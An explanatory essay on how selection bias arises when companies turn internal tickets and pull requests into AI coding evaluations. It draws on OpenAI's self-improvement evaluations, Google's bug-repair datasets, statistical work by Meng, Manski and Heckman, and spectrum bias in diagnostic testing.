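# Selection bias in choosing which internal tickets become AI evaluation tasks

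## How internal work becomes an evaluation task

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks that a developer gives a model to measure what it can do. Tasks that measure coding ability often come from real past work. Evaluators choose a bug fix or feature that someone has already completed, restore the code to its state before the change, and ask an AI agent (a model that can run commands and edit files by itself) to do the job again. AI companies and other software firms have years of such work in their records, and some have built evaluations from it.

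Only part of that work can become evaluation tasks, and that part may be easier for an agent than the rest. An agent's success rate on the kept tasks may therefore differ from its success rate on all the work. Selection bias is the part of that difference caused by which items the evaluators kept.

How much the gap matters depends on what people do with the score. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a report on safety tests, called a system card, with each major model. With the o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, it began reporting under a version of its Preparedness Framework (its policy on dangerous capabilities) that tracks AI self-improvement alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, equates "High" capability in self-improvement with that of a good mid-career research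 engineer. OpenAI uses scores on several evaluations, including one made from its own engineering work, to rule out that the model had reached that level.

Journalists and researchers read such scores as progress towards an automated researcher. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports a 16-point gain on OpenAI's internal suite of research tasks directly after quoting the OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi as saying that "the automated researcher is pretty close". Shi was talking about a particular training job the model had carried out, but a reader could easily connect the remark to the gain.

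If the kept tasks are easier than the real work, scores are biased upward. Failing most of them is then stronger evidence that a model could not replace an engineer, but passing most of them is weaker evidence that it could. For a long time OpenAI needed its scores only to rule out High capability. That changed in November 2026, when the company determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement, the first model it has released externally to do so, according to a system card passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Once a developer concludes that a model has reached the threshold, any upward bias matters much more.

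### One ticket and the ways to lose it

A ticket is a recorded item of work in a company's tracking system, such as a bug report or a feature request. An invented example reads, in full, "training run stalls on some nodes since Tuesday". A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and nodes are the machines the computation runs across.

Suppose the ticket has the following history. On Tuesday, another team updated a network driver on part of the cluster. A process on those machines now occasionally hangs, waiting for a message that never arrives. An engineer spends two days comparing logs, hears about the driver from a colleague over lunch, and persuades the other team to restore the old one. She also adds a timeout to the training code so that next time the job will crash with an error instead of hanging silently. She submits the timeout as a pull request, a proposed code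 change for colleagues to review, and they merge it into the codebase.

The engineer could easily have noticed the stall, restarted the job on other machines and moved on without filing a ticket. Evaluators draw tasks from a list, called the sampling frame, and cannot select work that is missing from it. The frame will almost always be narrower than the work mix, which is all the work an organisation does in a period, recorded or not, in its real proportions. A frame of merged pull requests is narrower still. From this episode, it would contain only the few lines that add a timeout, not the two days of diagnosis or the driver rollback.

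Somebody may also have to nominate the ticket. If the company asks its staff for good test problems, the engineer will probably think first of a cleaner bug, or of a harder one that she is proud of solving. So nomination could make the tasks easier or harder.

Say she nominates it anyway. To reproduce the stall, an agent needs cluster access, meaning permission and capacity to run jobs on the company's shared training hardware. Evaluators who want to repeat the task many times on every new model have good reason not to provide that access each time. They could supply saved logs instead, but then the agent could only read the records, not investigate a live run. Or they could make the problem smaller. For the small language-model training task in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the agent gets a single H100, a high-end AI chip. OpenAI cautions that the task does not demonstrate an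 ability to design and operate training runs at frontier scale.

The ticket's wording also relies on team context. Colleagues know which nodes it means and what happened on Tuesday, or can find out from chats and internal documents, but an agent in a sealed test environment cannot. The evaluators can drop the ticket or rewrite it so that the agent can do the task from the written description and the files supplied: "The call that synchronises workers can block forever. Add a ten-minute timeout and raise an error." This version is fair and easy to grade, but it removes most of the difficulty. Rewriting is not strictly selection, since the item stays in the set, but it moves the score in the same direction, and an outsider who sees only the score cannot separate the two effects.

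The last step is grading, usually with a fail-to-pass test, an automated test that fails before the correct change and passes after it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes how SWE-bench, a widely used public benchmark, uses these tests. Each problem pairs a resolved issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the pull request that resolved it, and the graders run tests that failed on the old code. A timeout can be graded this way fairly well, but the driver rollback can't, because no test in the repository starts passing when some machines get their old driver back.

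Even where a test exists, passing it is a lower bar than the one colleagues apply. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, notes that benchmarks are "clean and verifiable in ways the real world is not". For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), it had four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written pull requests as though deciding whether to accept them. They would have rejected many that passed the benchmark's tests. METR was studying the grader and held the tasks fixed, but the same preference for automatic grading also determines which tasks are included, because work that only a person can judge takes more effort to score.

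A filter is any rule for deciding whether a candidate item stays in the evaluation, and the keep rate for a type of item is the share that passes every filter. The keep rate may be high for small bug fixes that come with a test, but it is probably close to zero for tickets like the stalled training run.

### Defective items and costly items

Evaluators have good reason to drop defective items, which would fail a correct solution or have no determinate answer. For example, a hidden test might require the exact words of an error message that the task description never mentions, so an agent that implements a timeout correctly would still fail. Other items are fair but take more machine time or expert time than the evaluators want to spend. A competent engineer with ordinary access could do them, and a competent reviewer could judge the results. Dropping defective items improves the measurement,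 but dropping these fair ones narrows it to the part of the work that needs little machine or expert time.

OpenAI openly omits parts of some public benchmarks for practical reasons. MLE-bench consists of 75 machine learning contests from the website Kaggle. For GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI ran 30 of them, which it chose as the most interesting and diverse among those under 50 gigabytes and 10 hours. PaperBench asks an agent to replicate 20 research papers, and OpenAI used ten that each need less than 10 gigabytes of external data. It also ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, because of infrastructure problems in porting it. Nothing in these explanations suggests that the omitted tasks were defective. A size limit biases the score only if larger contests are harder for agents, which they may not be.

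Defective tasks can be hard to tell apart from costly ones. OpenAI-Proof Q&A was a set of 20 research and engineering bottlenecks that had each delayed a major project at OpenAI by at least a day. The agent had to diagnose the cause from code and the records of the run. In the GPT-5.5 system card of April 2026, the best of the three models OpenAI compared scored 5.8%. In July, OpenAI dropped the set from the GPT-5.6 card, explaining that some problems were "not solvable under test conditions".

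Whether a task is defective depends partly on the environment the evaluators build around it, so removing only broken tasks can still skew the sample. A problem that nobody could solve from the materials supplied should not be scored. But teams at OpenAI had solved these problems, presumably with access to the cluster, the chat history and each other. If a problem became unsolvable because the test environment lacked those things, a decision about cost made it defective, and removing it excludes the kind of work that depends on access and context. OpenAI does not explain in that passage what was missing or how many of the 20 problems were affected.

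### What OpenAI discloses about its pull-request tasks

The main public example of an AI laboratory testing models on its own code changes is an evaluation that OpenAI called OpenAI PRs. Its stated purpose is to measure progress towards automating the job of an OpenAI research engineer. In the December 2025 addendum, OpenAI says the evaluators take an employee's pull request and restore the repository to its state before that change. The agent receives a prompt describing the required changes and edits the files, using command-line tools and Python. The attempt succeeds only if it passes all the hidden unit tests for that task. People write the prompts, tests and hints.

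A human-written prompt that describes the required changes is much more specific than a ticket like "stalls on some nodes since Tuesday", because its writer knows what the change was. OpenAI does not explain how much of the original vagueness the prompts keep, or when an agent gets the hints. The human-written tests slightly reduce the selection bias if people write them specially for the evaluation, because a pull request that originally came without a test can still be included. The practical filter is then whether somebody could write a decent test with reasonable effort.

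OpenAI's only statement about selection is that the tasks come directly from internal pull requests. It does not give the number of tasks in OpenAI PRs, although the headings for MLE-bench and PaperBench include theirs (n=30 and n=10). It also gives no dates, list of repositories, rule for choosing pull requests, or share of candidates it kept. The score appears only in a figure, with the comment that GPT-5.2-Codex did as well as GPT-5.2-Thinking. Confidentiality explains why OpenAI would not publish the tasks, but it is less clear what it would lose by publishing the number of tasks, or the share of candidates it rejected and why. Google and Meta have published more about how they filtered comparable collections.

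Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) listed an evaluation called Monorepo-Bench in place of OpenAI PRs. The procedure is nearly the same, and the tasks are "pull-request style contributions" in a large internal repository. In the section on self-improvement, OpenAI doesn't say whether this is the old set under a new name, part of it, or a new collection, and again gives no task count or selection rule. OpenAI kept Monorepo-Bench for the GPT-5.5 card and dropped it in July, when it reported that the evaluation was becoming saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the test to separate them.

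Developers may also remove tasks because they are saturated, meaning agents already do them well, regardless of defects or cost. This lowers later scores relative to the actual mix of work. OpenAI's revision of MLE-bench partly does this too, replacing saturated problems with newer ones. A developer that filters for cheap tasks and also retires easy ones pushes its score in opposite directions, and the net effect is not obvious to outsiders.

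The suite in the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 contains no pull-request evaluation. The most similar evaluation uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's internal research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. OpenAI discloses the number of bugs and their rough difficulty, which is an improvement, but not how it found them or how many others it considered. Astra scored 78.05%, consistent with solving 32 of the 41, and OpenAI notes that this is below its indicative threshold for High capability. On a set that small, replacing four bugs that the model solves with four that it does not would lower the score by nearly ten points.

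OpenAI uses debugging tasks because many of them require a search through large quantities of information but no novel infrastructure, so they may be "an early bellwether" for research capability. The company expects agents to get good at this kind of work before they get good at some other research work, which is a reason not to read 78% as a success rate for research in general. In the April card, OpenAI sorted the bugs by very rough estimates of how long an experienced researcher would have needed, and GPT-5.5 was less reliable on bugs with longer estimates. The grading standard was generous and counted any help that would unblock the researcher, including a partial explanation.

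### The question in testable form

The suspicion is that kept tasks are more often self-contained, well specified and automatically checkable than the internal work as a whole, and that agents do better on them for that reason. The first claim can be true without the second. If the keep rate is 50% for tidy bug fixes and 2% for cluster faults, but agents succeed equally often at both, the evaluation is unrepresentative but its score is still about right. Testing the suspicion therefore means dividing the work into strata, groups of items of one type, and finding both the keep rate and the success rate in each.

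Some evidence suggests that success varies a lot by task type. In *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its researchers use coding agents, OpenAI estimates that agents working on their own succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models. If researchers mostly hand over jobs they expect an agent to manage, the rates across all such work would be lower.

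The pattern does not fit well with the simple version of the suspicion. Agents did best at watching training runs, which seldom ends in a pull request, and worst on serving code, which is the kind of work pull requests capture. On these numbers, drawing tasks from pull requests would make agents look weaker than they are across the full mix of work. The later filters could reverse that if they keep mainly the easy code changes, but whether the effect is strong enough depends on how closely keep rates and success rates are correlated.

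## How much a filter can raise a score

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Xiao-Li Meng, 2018) derives an exact formula for how much that correlation matters. The paper deals with surveys and administrative records, where the people who answer are rarely a random sample of everyone, but the formula works equally well for tickets. Meng calls it a trivial variation on a 1954 result by Hartley and Ross.

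Suppose that every item in the work mix has a ticket. Let S be 1 for a ticket that the agent would solve and 0 for one that it would not. Let K be 1 for a ticket that the evaluators keep and 0 for one that they drop. Write E for the average over all tickets. The success rate on all work is then E[S], and the keep rate, P(kept), is E[K]. The average of the product, E[SK], is the share of all tickets that the agent would solve and the evaluators keep, so the success rate on kept tasks is E[SK] / E[K]. Subtracting the rate on all work from the rate on kept tasks gives:

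E[SK] / E[K] − E[S] = (E[SK] − E[S] × E[K]) / E[K] = Cov(S, K) / P(kept)

The last step uses the definition of covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together.

The score is therefore biased only if evaluators keep solvable tickets at a different rate from unsolvable ones. The sign of the covariance gives the direction of the bias. As Meng emphasises, this holds however the tickets were selected, because the formula only rearranges the difference on its left-hand side.

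The bias is the covariance divided by the keep rate, so a small keep rate permits a large bias. Say the agent would solve 41.5% of all tickets. If the evaluators keep 90% of them, they can raise the score to at most 46.1%, by dropping only tickets that the agent would fail. If they keep 22%, the score could be anything from 0% to 100%. But a small keep rate doesn't cause bias by itself. If the evaluators run a random half of their tasks to save money, they halve both the covariance and the keep rate on average, which leaves the bias unchanged.

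Collecting more tasks through the same filter doesn't help either. Meng uses the example of the 2016 US presidential election, where survey data suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support to the survey. Even with a correlation that small, an estimate of Trump's vote share based on answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than one based on a random sample of about 400.

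The formula covers only the effect of selection, so any error from rewritten tickets or lenient tests is additional. S has to mean the same thing for kept and dropped tickets, for instance that the agent would do the job to a competent reviewer's satisfaction if it had an engineer's access.

### A thousand invented tickets

The numbers in this table are invented, and are not estimates of any company's records.

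| Type of ticket | Tickets | Agent's success rate | Keep rate | Kept | Kept and solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-contained and tested | 300 | 70% | 60% | 180 | 126 |
| Needs team context | 400 | 35% | 10% | 40 | 14 |
| Needs the cluster | 200 | 25% | 2% | 4 | 1 |
| No automatic check | 100 | 15% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 41.5% | 22.4% | 224 | 141 |

The agent would solve 415 of the 1,000 tickets, or 41.5%. The evaluators keep 224 of them, and the agent solves 141 of those, or 62.9%, so the filter raises its score by 21.4 percentage points. The formula gives the same answer. If keeping and solving were unrelated, 9.3% of tickets (41.5% of 22.4%) would be both kept and solved. The actual share is 14.1%, so the covariance is 0.048, and dividing that by the keep rate of 0.224 gives 0.214.

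The evaluators in this example select only for tasks that take few resources to run and can be graded automatically, not for tasks the agent can solve. This raises the share of self-contained tickets from 30% of the work to 80% of the evaluation. The correlation between whether a ticket is kept and whether the agent solves it is a modest 0.23.

The bias depends heavily on how much success rates vary between ticket types. If the keep rates stayed the same but the success rates were 50%, 45%, 40% and 35%, the agent would solve 44.5% of all tickets and 48.9% of the kept ones, a bias of only 4.4 points.

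The increase could also be larger than 21.4 points. The table is based on the assumption that evaluators keep hard and easy tickets of each type equally often, but they probably keep easy ones more often. Self-contained bugs with a clear description and a ready-made test, for example, may well be easier than the rest. Suppose the agent solves 80% of the self-contained tickets that evaluators keep and 55% of those they drop. It still solves 70% of self-contained tickets overall, but its score rises to 71.0%. Reweighting the kept tasks by type would not correct this extra error.

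### What the dropped tickets could contain

An outsider sees the score and, at best, the number of tickets that the evaluators dropped. *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1988) works out what one can conclude from such data without any assumption about the missing cases. When the outcome is yes or no, the method is to assume first that every missing case is a failure, then that every one is a success.

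In the example, the first assumption gives 141 successes in 1,000 and the second gives 917 (141 + 776), so the true rate could be anywhere from 14.1% to 91.7%. The width of this range always equals the share of missing cases, here 77.6 percentage points, whatever the agent scored on the rest.

Manski applies the method to a study of homelessness in Minneapolis. The researchers interviewed 106 homeless men in December 1985 and could find only 64 of them six months later. Of those 64, 21 (33%) had a home. For all 106, the bounds on that share are 20% and 59%, which still narrow down how often people leave homelessness. With three-quarters of the cases missing, as in the ticket example, the bounds rule out very little. They always contain the score on the kept tasks, so they can't show on their own that this score is too high.

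Assuming that agents do no better on dropped tickets than on kept ones narrows the range for the true rate to between 14.1% and 62.9%. But that assumption is the suspicion being tested, so it can't be used as evidence. Outsiders can't compute even the wider range for OpenAI's pull-request evaluations, because OpenAI does not disclose how many candidates it rejected.

James Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, took a different approach and modelled the selection itself. His example in the 1977 working paper is women's wages. Researchers see a wage only for women who have a job, and those women are not a random sample. Heckman writes one equation for the wage and another for whether the woman works, each with a term for influences that the researcher cannot observe. If both unobserved terms follow a bell curve, the expected wage among working women with given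 characteristics is:

population average + (σ₁₂ / √σ₂₂) × λ

Here σ₁₂ is the covariance between the unobserved influences on wages and on working, and σ₂₂ is the variance of the unobserved influences on working. The factor λ shrinks towards zero as the probability of working rises. So the bias again depends on the link between selection and outcome and on how rare selection is. A regression on working women alone omits the added term, which is why Heckman describes selection bias as a kind of omitted-variable bias. He corrects for this by estimating λ from data on who works and including it in the wage regression.

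Heckman identifies two sources of selection. People may select themselves, as when a woman decides whether to take a job, or the analyst may select them, for example by using only the records of couples who stayed married throughout the study. Both have the same mathematical effect, so the score on a set of tickets is the same whether an engineer never nominated a cluster fault or an evaluator threw it out later.

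Estimating the bias afterwards depends on what the company recorded about the tickets it rejected. Heckman calls a sample censored if the data allow an estimate of each case's chance of getting in, and truncated if they do not. A company has a censored sample if it logs every candidate ticket and the reason for each rejection, and a truncated one if it keeps only the finished evaluation. Even a full log leaves out work that nobody recorded, so the sample is truncated with respect to that work.

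Selection does not necessarily bias every estimate made from a sample. When Heckman applied his method to a 1967 survey of women aged 30 to 44, he found that selection bias was important in estimates of how much they worked, but found little evidence of it in estimates of their hourly wage. He also warned against assuming that the women who work are the more productive ones.

### Clear-cut cases in medicine

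Doctors have had this problem with diagnostic tests. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) reviewed a series of investigations to find out why many tests had looked promising at first but proved worthless. One reason was that the studies had covered too narrow a range of patients, with or without the disease, which can make a test look better than it is at both confirming the disease and ruling it out.

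This later became known as spectrum bias. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that most test errors occur in people close to the line between sick and healthy. A pregnancy test will look more accurate at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either clearly pregnant or accompanying someone who is, than in the wider community, where some are in the first days of pregnancy.

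One of the two tests that Ransohoff and Feinstein discuss measures carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance in the blood that some cancers raise. Early work had detected it in 35 of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum. Jubert, Talbott and Maycroft (1978), in *Characteristics of adenocarcinomas of the colorectum*, found a raised level before surgery in only 58% of 97 such patients. The test missed early-stage tumours more often. Differences in patients probably explain part of the gap, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

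A more recent study deliberately filtered real data, which gives a cleaner measurement of the filter's effect. Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, compared coronavirus antibody tests on blood samples from 856 residents of a German county, using a laboratory measurement of virus-blocking antibodies as the true answer. They then removed the 241 samples with borderline values on that measurement and recalculated the results. They fixed the exclusion rule in advance and ran the analysis only once. The table gives each test's sensitivity, which is the share of people with virus-blocking antibodies that the test detects.

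| Antibody test | All samples | Without borderline samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% |
| In-house test | 89.2% | 98.2% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% |
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% |

The filtered results were close to what the manufacturers had reported. All four tests improved, and the weakest improved most, so the gap between the best and the worst narrowed from 12 points to about 4. Roche's nucleoprotein test also replaced its spike test as the highest scorer, but its half-point lead is well within the margin of error.

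Self-contained tickets may be the software equivalent of clear-cut blood samples, but the comparison is limited. Borderline samples are difficult for a test almost by definition, whereas someone has to check whether agents do worse on tickets that need the cluster.

### The same filter on two later models

The narrower differences matter to anyone who uses an evaluation to track progress. Suppose the company runs two later models on the same invented tickets with the same filter. Model 1 is the agent from the earlier table.

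| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-contained and tested | 70% | 95% | 99% |
| Needs team context | 35% | 60% | 85% |
| Needs the cluster | 25% | 45% | 75% |
| No automatic check | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| **All work** | 41.5% | 64.0% | 83.7% |
| **Kept tasks** | 62.9% | 87.9% | 96.1% |

From Model 1 to Model 2, the score on kept tasks rises by 24.9 points and the success rate on all work rises by 22.5 points, so the evaluation tracks progress fairly well but overstates how well each model performs. If a developer had set a warning threshold at 85%, Model 2's score would cross it even though the model still fails more than a third of the real work.

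From Model 2 to Model 3, the rate on all work rises by 19.7 points, but the score rises by only 8.2. Model 3 improves most on tickets that need context, cluster access or human judgement, and the filter removed most of those. The evaluation consists mostly of self-contained tickets, on which there was almost no room left to improve. As well as overstating the rate on all work, the filter therefore hides later progress, and someone who looked only at the scores might conclude that progress had slowed sharply even though the agent had become much more useful.

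In the last step, the failure rate falls by about two-thirds on kept tasks, from 12.1% to 3.9%, but by only slightly more than half on all work. By this measure, the improvement looks larger on the evaluation than it was. But Model 3 fails only about nine of the 224 kept tasks, and if a few of those are defective, the evaluation can hardly measure any further improvement.

Manski's bounds are even wider for the change between two models' scores than for either score, because the widths of the two scores' bounds add. The change from Model 2 to Model 3 could be anywhere from a fall of 75.8 points to a rise of 79.4, based on the kept tasks alone. If we assume that Model 3 solves at least as many of the dropped tickets as Model 2, the gain is between 1.8 and 79.4 points.

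The order of the models is more robust than their scores. All three keep their places here because each beats the previous one on every type of ticket. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports something similar for real models. It compares scores on tasks made from real-world records, such as accident reports, with scores on tasks adapted from existing benchmarks and datasets. The benchmark-built tasks were harder by 10.4 points on average, yet the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99 across the 24 entries compared. The tasks came from different sources, so the 10.4-point gap doesn't measure the effect of filtering a single pool, but the comparison does show that scores can shift a lot while the ranking hardly changes. Filtered tickets may therefore still be useful for choosing between models, but they are much less reliable for judging whether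 a model can do an engineer's job.

### When the bias runs the other way

The covariance is negative when evaluators are more likely to keep a ticket the agent fails than one it solves. Staff could cause this by nominating notoriously hard tickets. Suppose they add back 150 of the 776 dropped tickets because several engineers had failed to solve each one, and Model 1 solves 15 of them. The evaluation now has 374 tasks, of which the model solves 156, for a score of 41.7%. That is almost exactly the true rate, but only because two errors happen to cancel, and they may not cancel for the next model. If staff instead add back 250 such tickets and the model solves 25, the score drops to 35.0%, below the true rate.

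Evaluators may also miss work that agents do well, possibly including the monitoring of training runs, where OpenAI put agents' success rate at 79%. Suppose the company has many of these jobs on top of the 1,000 tickets and nobody records them. Each one would reduce the bias by raising the true rate toward Model 1's score of 62.9%. The score would understate the true rate only if there were more than about 1,340 such jobs, which is more than all the recorded work.

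Retiring saturated tasks also lowers the score, though perhaps too little to matter much. For Model 2, the developer would have to retire about three-quarters of the solved tasks, without replacing them, to bring the score down from 87.9% to the true 64.0%.

A filter for well-specified tasks does not always inflate the score. *RealSWE* (2026), a benchmark that tests coding agents on realistic user requests, started with 1,229 tasks from two public benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. It kept only the 403 tasks that contained every required category of information, then dropped 22 of these because they had received the lowest score on a critical criterion. The remaining 381 tasks were no easier for agents than the 848 excluded ones, needed no smaller code changes and were no more concentrated in a few projects. Keeping only 31% of the pool could have created a large upward bias,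 but none appeared. However, the comparison could not detect bias from the original benchmarks' own filters, which every task in the pool had already passed.

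## What published selection procedures remove

Google and Meta have both published the rules they used to turn internal records into evaluation tasks, and explained most of them. Google's account, from January 2025, is still one of the few full descriptions of how a company chose tasks from its own tickets, though its scores are now out of date as a measure of what models can do.

### Google's 178 bugs

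*Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (Rondon, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an AI agent can fix bugs in Google's own code. Most of that code is written in many languages and kept in a single huge repository. Google's staff and automated tools file bugs in an internal tracking system called GITS. The researchers selected 178 of these bugs for a set called GITS-Eval.

They rejected drawing bugs at random as a "non-starter" because each task needs a test that is easy to run, and many bugs have none. They concede that a random sample would help describe the population of bugs, but argue that it tells developers little about how to improve an agent and gives no repeatable measure of progress. Some bugs also need abilities that the agent temporarily lacked, such as reading a screenshot, and failures on those would make the results harder to interpret. These are good reasons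 if the aim is to build a better agent, but weaker ones if it is to estimate how much of the work an agent can do.

The filters ran in four phases. Phase 0 defined a pool of fixed bugs, and phase 1 kept those where the evaluators could check a fix. Phase 2 automatically dropped bugs that the agent or the test setup could not yet handle. In phase 3, the researchers ran the tests and reviewed the remaining bugs by hand. The reasons in the table are Google's, and the last column is an inference from each rule.

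| Phase | Rule | Stated reason | Work it excludes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The record is a bug with the status "fixed" | Defines the pool | Features, migrations, unsolved bugs |
| 0 | One bug has one patch, and the reverse | Clear link between report and fix | Faults that took several changes, or none to the code |
| 0 | The researchers can access the bug and its fix | They need to analyse both | Restricted projects |
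| 0 | The description is not empty | None given | Tickets that consist of a title |
| 0 | Main repository only, no external reports | The agent works only in that repository; none given for external reports | Other repositories, outside users' reports |
| 0 | Fix dated 26 June to 30 August 2024, for a bug filed at most a year before that window | Repeatable, and too recent for the model to have seen | Bugs that stayed open for much longer |
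| 1 | No SQL, HTML, CSS or configuration files | Hard to test | Database, page layout and configuration work |
| 1 | For human-reported bugs, the fix changes a test file and a source file | Evaluators can check an agent's fix | Bugs that engineers fixed without touching a test |
| 2 | The fix is under 150 lines | Tractability | Large fixes |
| 2 | No images or video in the description | The agent could not use them | Many visual bugs |
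| 2 | For human-reported bugs, no link to the internal integration-test platform | Probably means long test runs | Faults that appear when several systems run together |
| 3 | Tests fail before the fix, pass after it and give stable results | The test really detects the bug | Some intermittent faults |
| 3 | No "magic constants", meaning names or values that the tests require and nobody could guess | A correct fix could use a different name | Mostly defective tasks |

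Phase 0 would remove the invented ticket "training run stalls on some nodes since Tuesday" if the engineer had entered that as the title and left the description blank. If the ticket had a description, her timeout could pass every phase, provided she added a stable test in the same patch.

Only the phase 3 rules are aimed mainly at defective items. Nearly all the others drop work that somebody at Google had completed, since every bug in the pool had a fix. Not all of these rules necessarily favour the agent. A configuration bug may need only a one-line change, so dropping such bugs could well make the remaining set harder. The paper's text gives no counts for the phases, so readers can't calculate the share of bugs kept or tell which rule removed the most.

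### What a 150-line limit costs

To find out how Google's bugs differ from public ones, Rondon and colleagues compared SWE-bench with a random sample of 2,000 Google bugs that had passed phase 1. They sampled after phase 1 because the later filters reflect the limits of their agent and infrastructure, which would have distorted the comparison.

Google's bugs looked harder than SWE-bench's by these measures. About 18% of Google's bug descriptions had two or more terms that looked like names from the code, compared with about 60% in SWE-bench. An agent can search for such names, so a report without them gives it less to start from. Google's fixes also changed up to twice as many files, and the edits were further apart within each file. About 40% of Google's fixes were under 100 lines, compared with nearly all of those in SWE-bench.

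The last figure is hard to reconcile with the justification for the 150-line limit. Rondon and colleagues describe 150 lines as the 90th percentile of bug-fix sizes in "a broad set of internal patches", which suggests that the limit removes only a tenth of the bugs. But if about 40% of phase 1 fixes are under 100 lines and 90% are under 150, about half must be between 100 and 150 lines, which would be a very strange distribution. If fixes become rarer as they get longer, there can be at most half as many between 100 and 150 lines as there are under 100, or about 20% of the total. The limit would then remove at least 40% of the phase 1 bugs.

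The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the two figures may describe different populations. For human-reported bugs, phase 1 requires a change to a test as well as to the source code, which would leave out many tiny fixes that a broad set of patches includes. Either way, the limit probably removes far more than a tenth of the bugs that reached it.

Even so, the final set's machine-reported bugs were comparable to those in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, and its human-reported bugs were more complex. An evaluation can therefore be easier than the company's own work and still harder than a public benchmark.

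### Why the agent did better on machine-reported bugs

Rondon and colleagues built a simple agent called Passerine, running on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model. It made 20 independent attempts at each bug, with up to 25 steps per attempt. They call a patch plausible if it passes the bug's tests, and valid if manual review finds it equivalent to the real fix. The table gives the share of bugs for which at least one of the 20 attempts succeeded.

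| Who or what reported the bug | Bugs | Plausible patch | Valid patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sanitizers (tools that detect memory errors and similar faults) | 50 | 78% | 62% |
| Test-order analyser (a tool that finds tests which pass or fail depending on their order) | 50 | 68% | 24% |
| All machine-reported | 100 | 73% | 43% |
| People | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |

Richer reports may explain part of the gap between machine-reported and human-reported bugs. The automated tools supply commands that reproduce the failure, and the test-order reports include the name of the test that has to run first. People provide such information much less often. Passerine often started on a machine-reported bug by running the test, but on a human-reported bug it had to search for the relevant code. When it failed to produce a plausible patch, it had still edited the right file in 53.8% of attempts on machine-reported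 bugs, compared with 3.5% on human-reported bugs.

Some of the failures seem to come from missing team context. Passerine sometimes tried to ask the user for more information but had no command for this. On other bugs, it wrote that it should open a document linked in the report, but it couldn't do that either.

However, the type of bug confounds the comparison. A memory error caught by a sanitizer differs from a person's complaint that a feature misbehaves, and the human-reported bugs also needed larger and more scattered fixes. Test-order bugs have rich reports too, but Passerine found a valid fix for 12 of 50 (24%), not much better than 14 of 78 (17.9%) for human-reported bugs. Most of the advantage in valid fixes for machine-reported bugs therefore comes from the sanitizer bugs. To isolate the effect of the report, an experiment would have to give an agent the same bugs with and without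 the extra information.

Grading also differs between the groups. The tests for test-order bugs check only one order, so a patch can pass without removing the fault. Of the 34 test-order bugs with a plausible patch, 22 had no valid one. For human-reported bugs, the researchers found the hidden test strict.

A single score would depend heavily on the mix of bug sources. Passerine found a plausible patch for 93 of the 178 bugs, or 52%. If automated tools filed only a tenth of Google's bugs, the same success rates for each source would give an overall score of 30%. Rondon and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the groups separately.

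### A further filter on the same bugs

Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Abstain and Validate*, collected 174 human-reported bugs at Google by nearly the same procedure. They list seven criteria:

- People reported the bug within a one-year period, and the code changes that closed it came after a recent cutoff date.
- The bug has a known fix and a fail-to-pass test.
- One bug corresponds to one code change.
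- The description has no screenshots.
- The change affects files in nine listed programming languages, and no SQL, HTML, CSS, configuration, binary or media files.
- The fix is under 150 lines.
- At most 31 test targets, which are groups of tests that the build system runs together, depend on the changed files.

The limit on test targets is new relative to the earlier rules. Cambronero and colleagues don't give a reason, but it presumably keeps the cost of testing down. The limit excludes fixes to widely shared code, where an engineer has to be especially careful because a mistake can break many other things.

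They then measured how a stricter filter changed the score, although their purpose was to spare engineers from reviewing patches likely to fail. Before the agent started on a bug, a smaller model read the report and predicted whether the agent would succeed. Its instructions included five guidelines: a clear problem, a precise location in the code, a simple and localised fix, enough information to reproduce the fault, and a self-contained report. The filter kept 39 of the 174 bugs.

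| | All 174 bugs | Kept bugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success in a single attempt | 11.3% | 21.1% |
| Success within 20 attempts | 27.0% | 44.7% |

These figures imply success rates on the dropped bugs of about 8.5% for a single attempt and 22% within 20 attempts. The filter kept 22% of the bugs, almost the same share as in the invented example of a thousand tickets. The bias here is about 10 points for a single attempt and 18 for 20 attempts, compared with 21.4 points in that example.

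An ordinary evaluation filter could have a smaller or larger effect than these 10 points. It could be smaller because most evaluators choose tasks for low cost and easy grading, which should pick out solvable bugs less efficiently than a model asked to predict success. It could be larger because the 10 points exclude any bias from Google's seven criteria. All 174 bugs had already passed those criteria, which had removed most of the large, visual and hard-to-test work.

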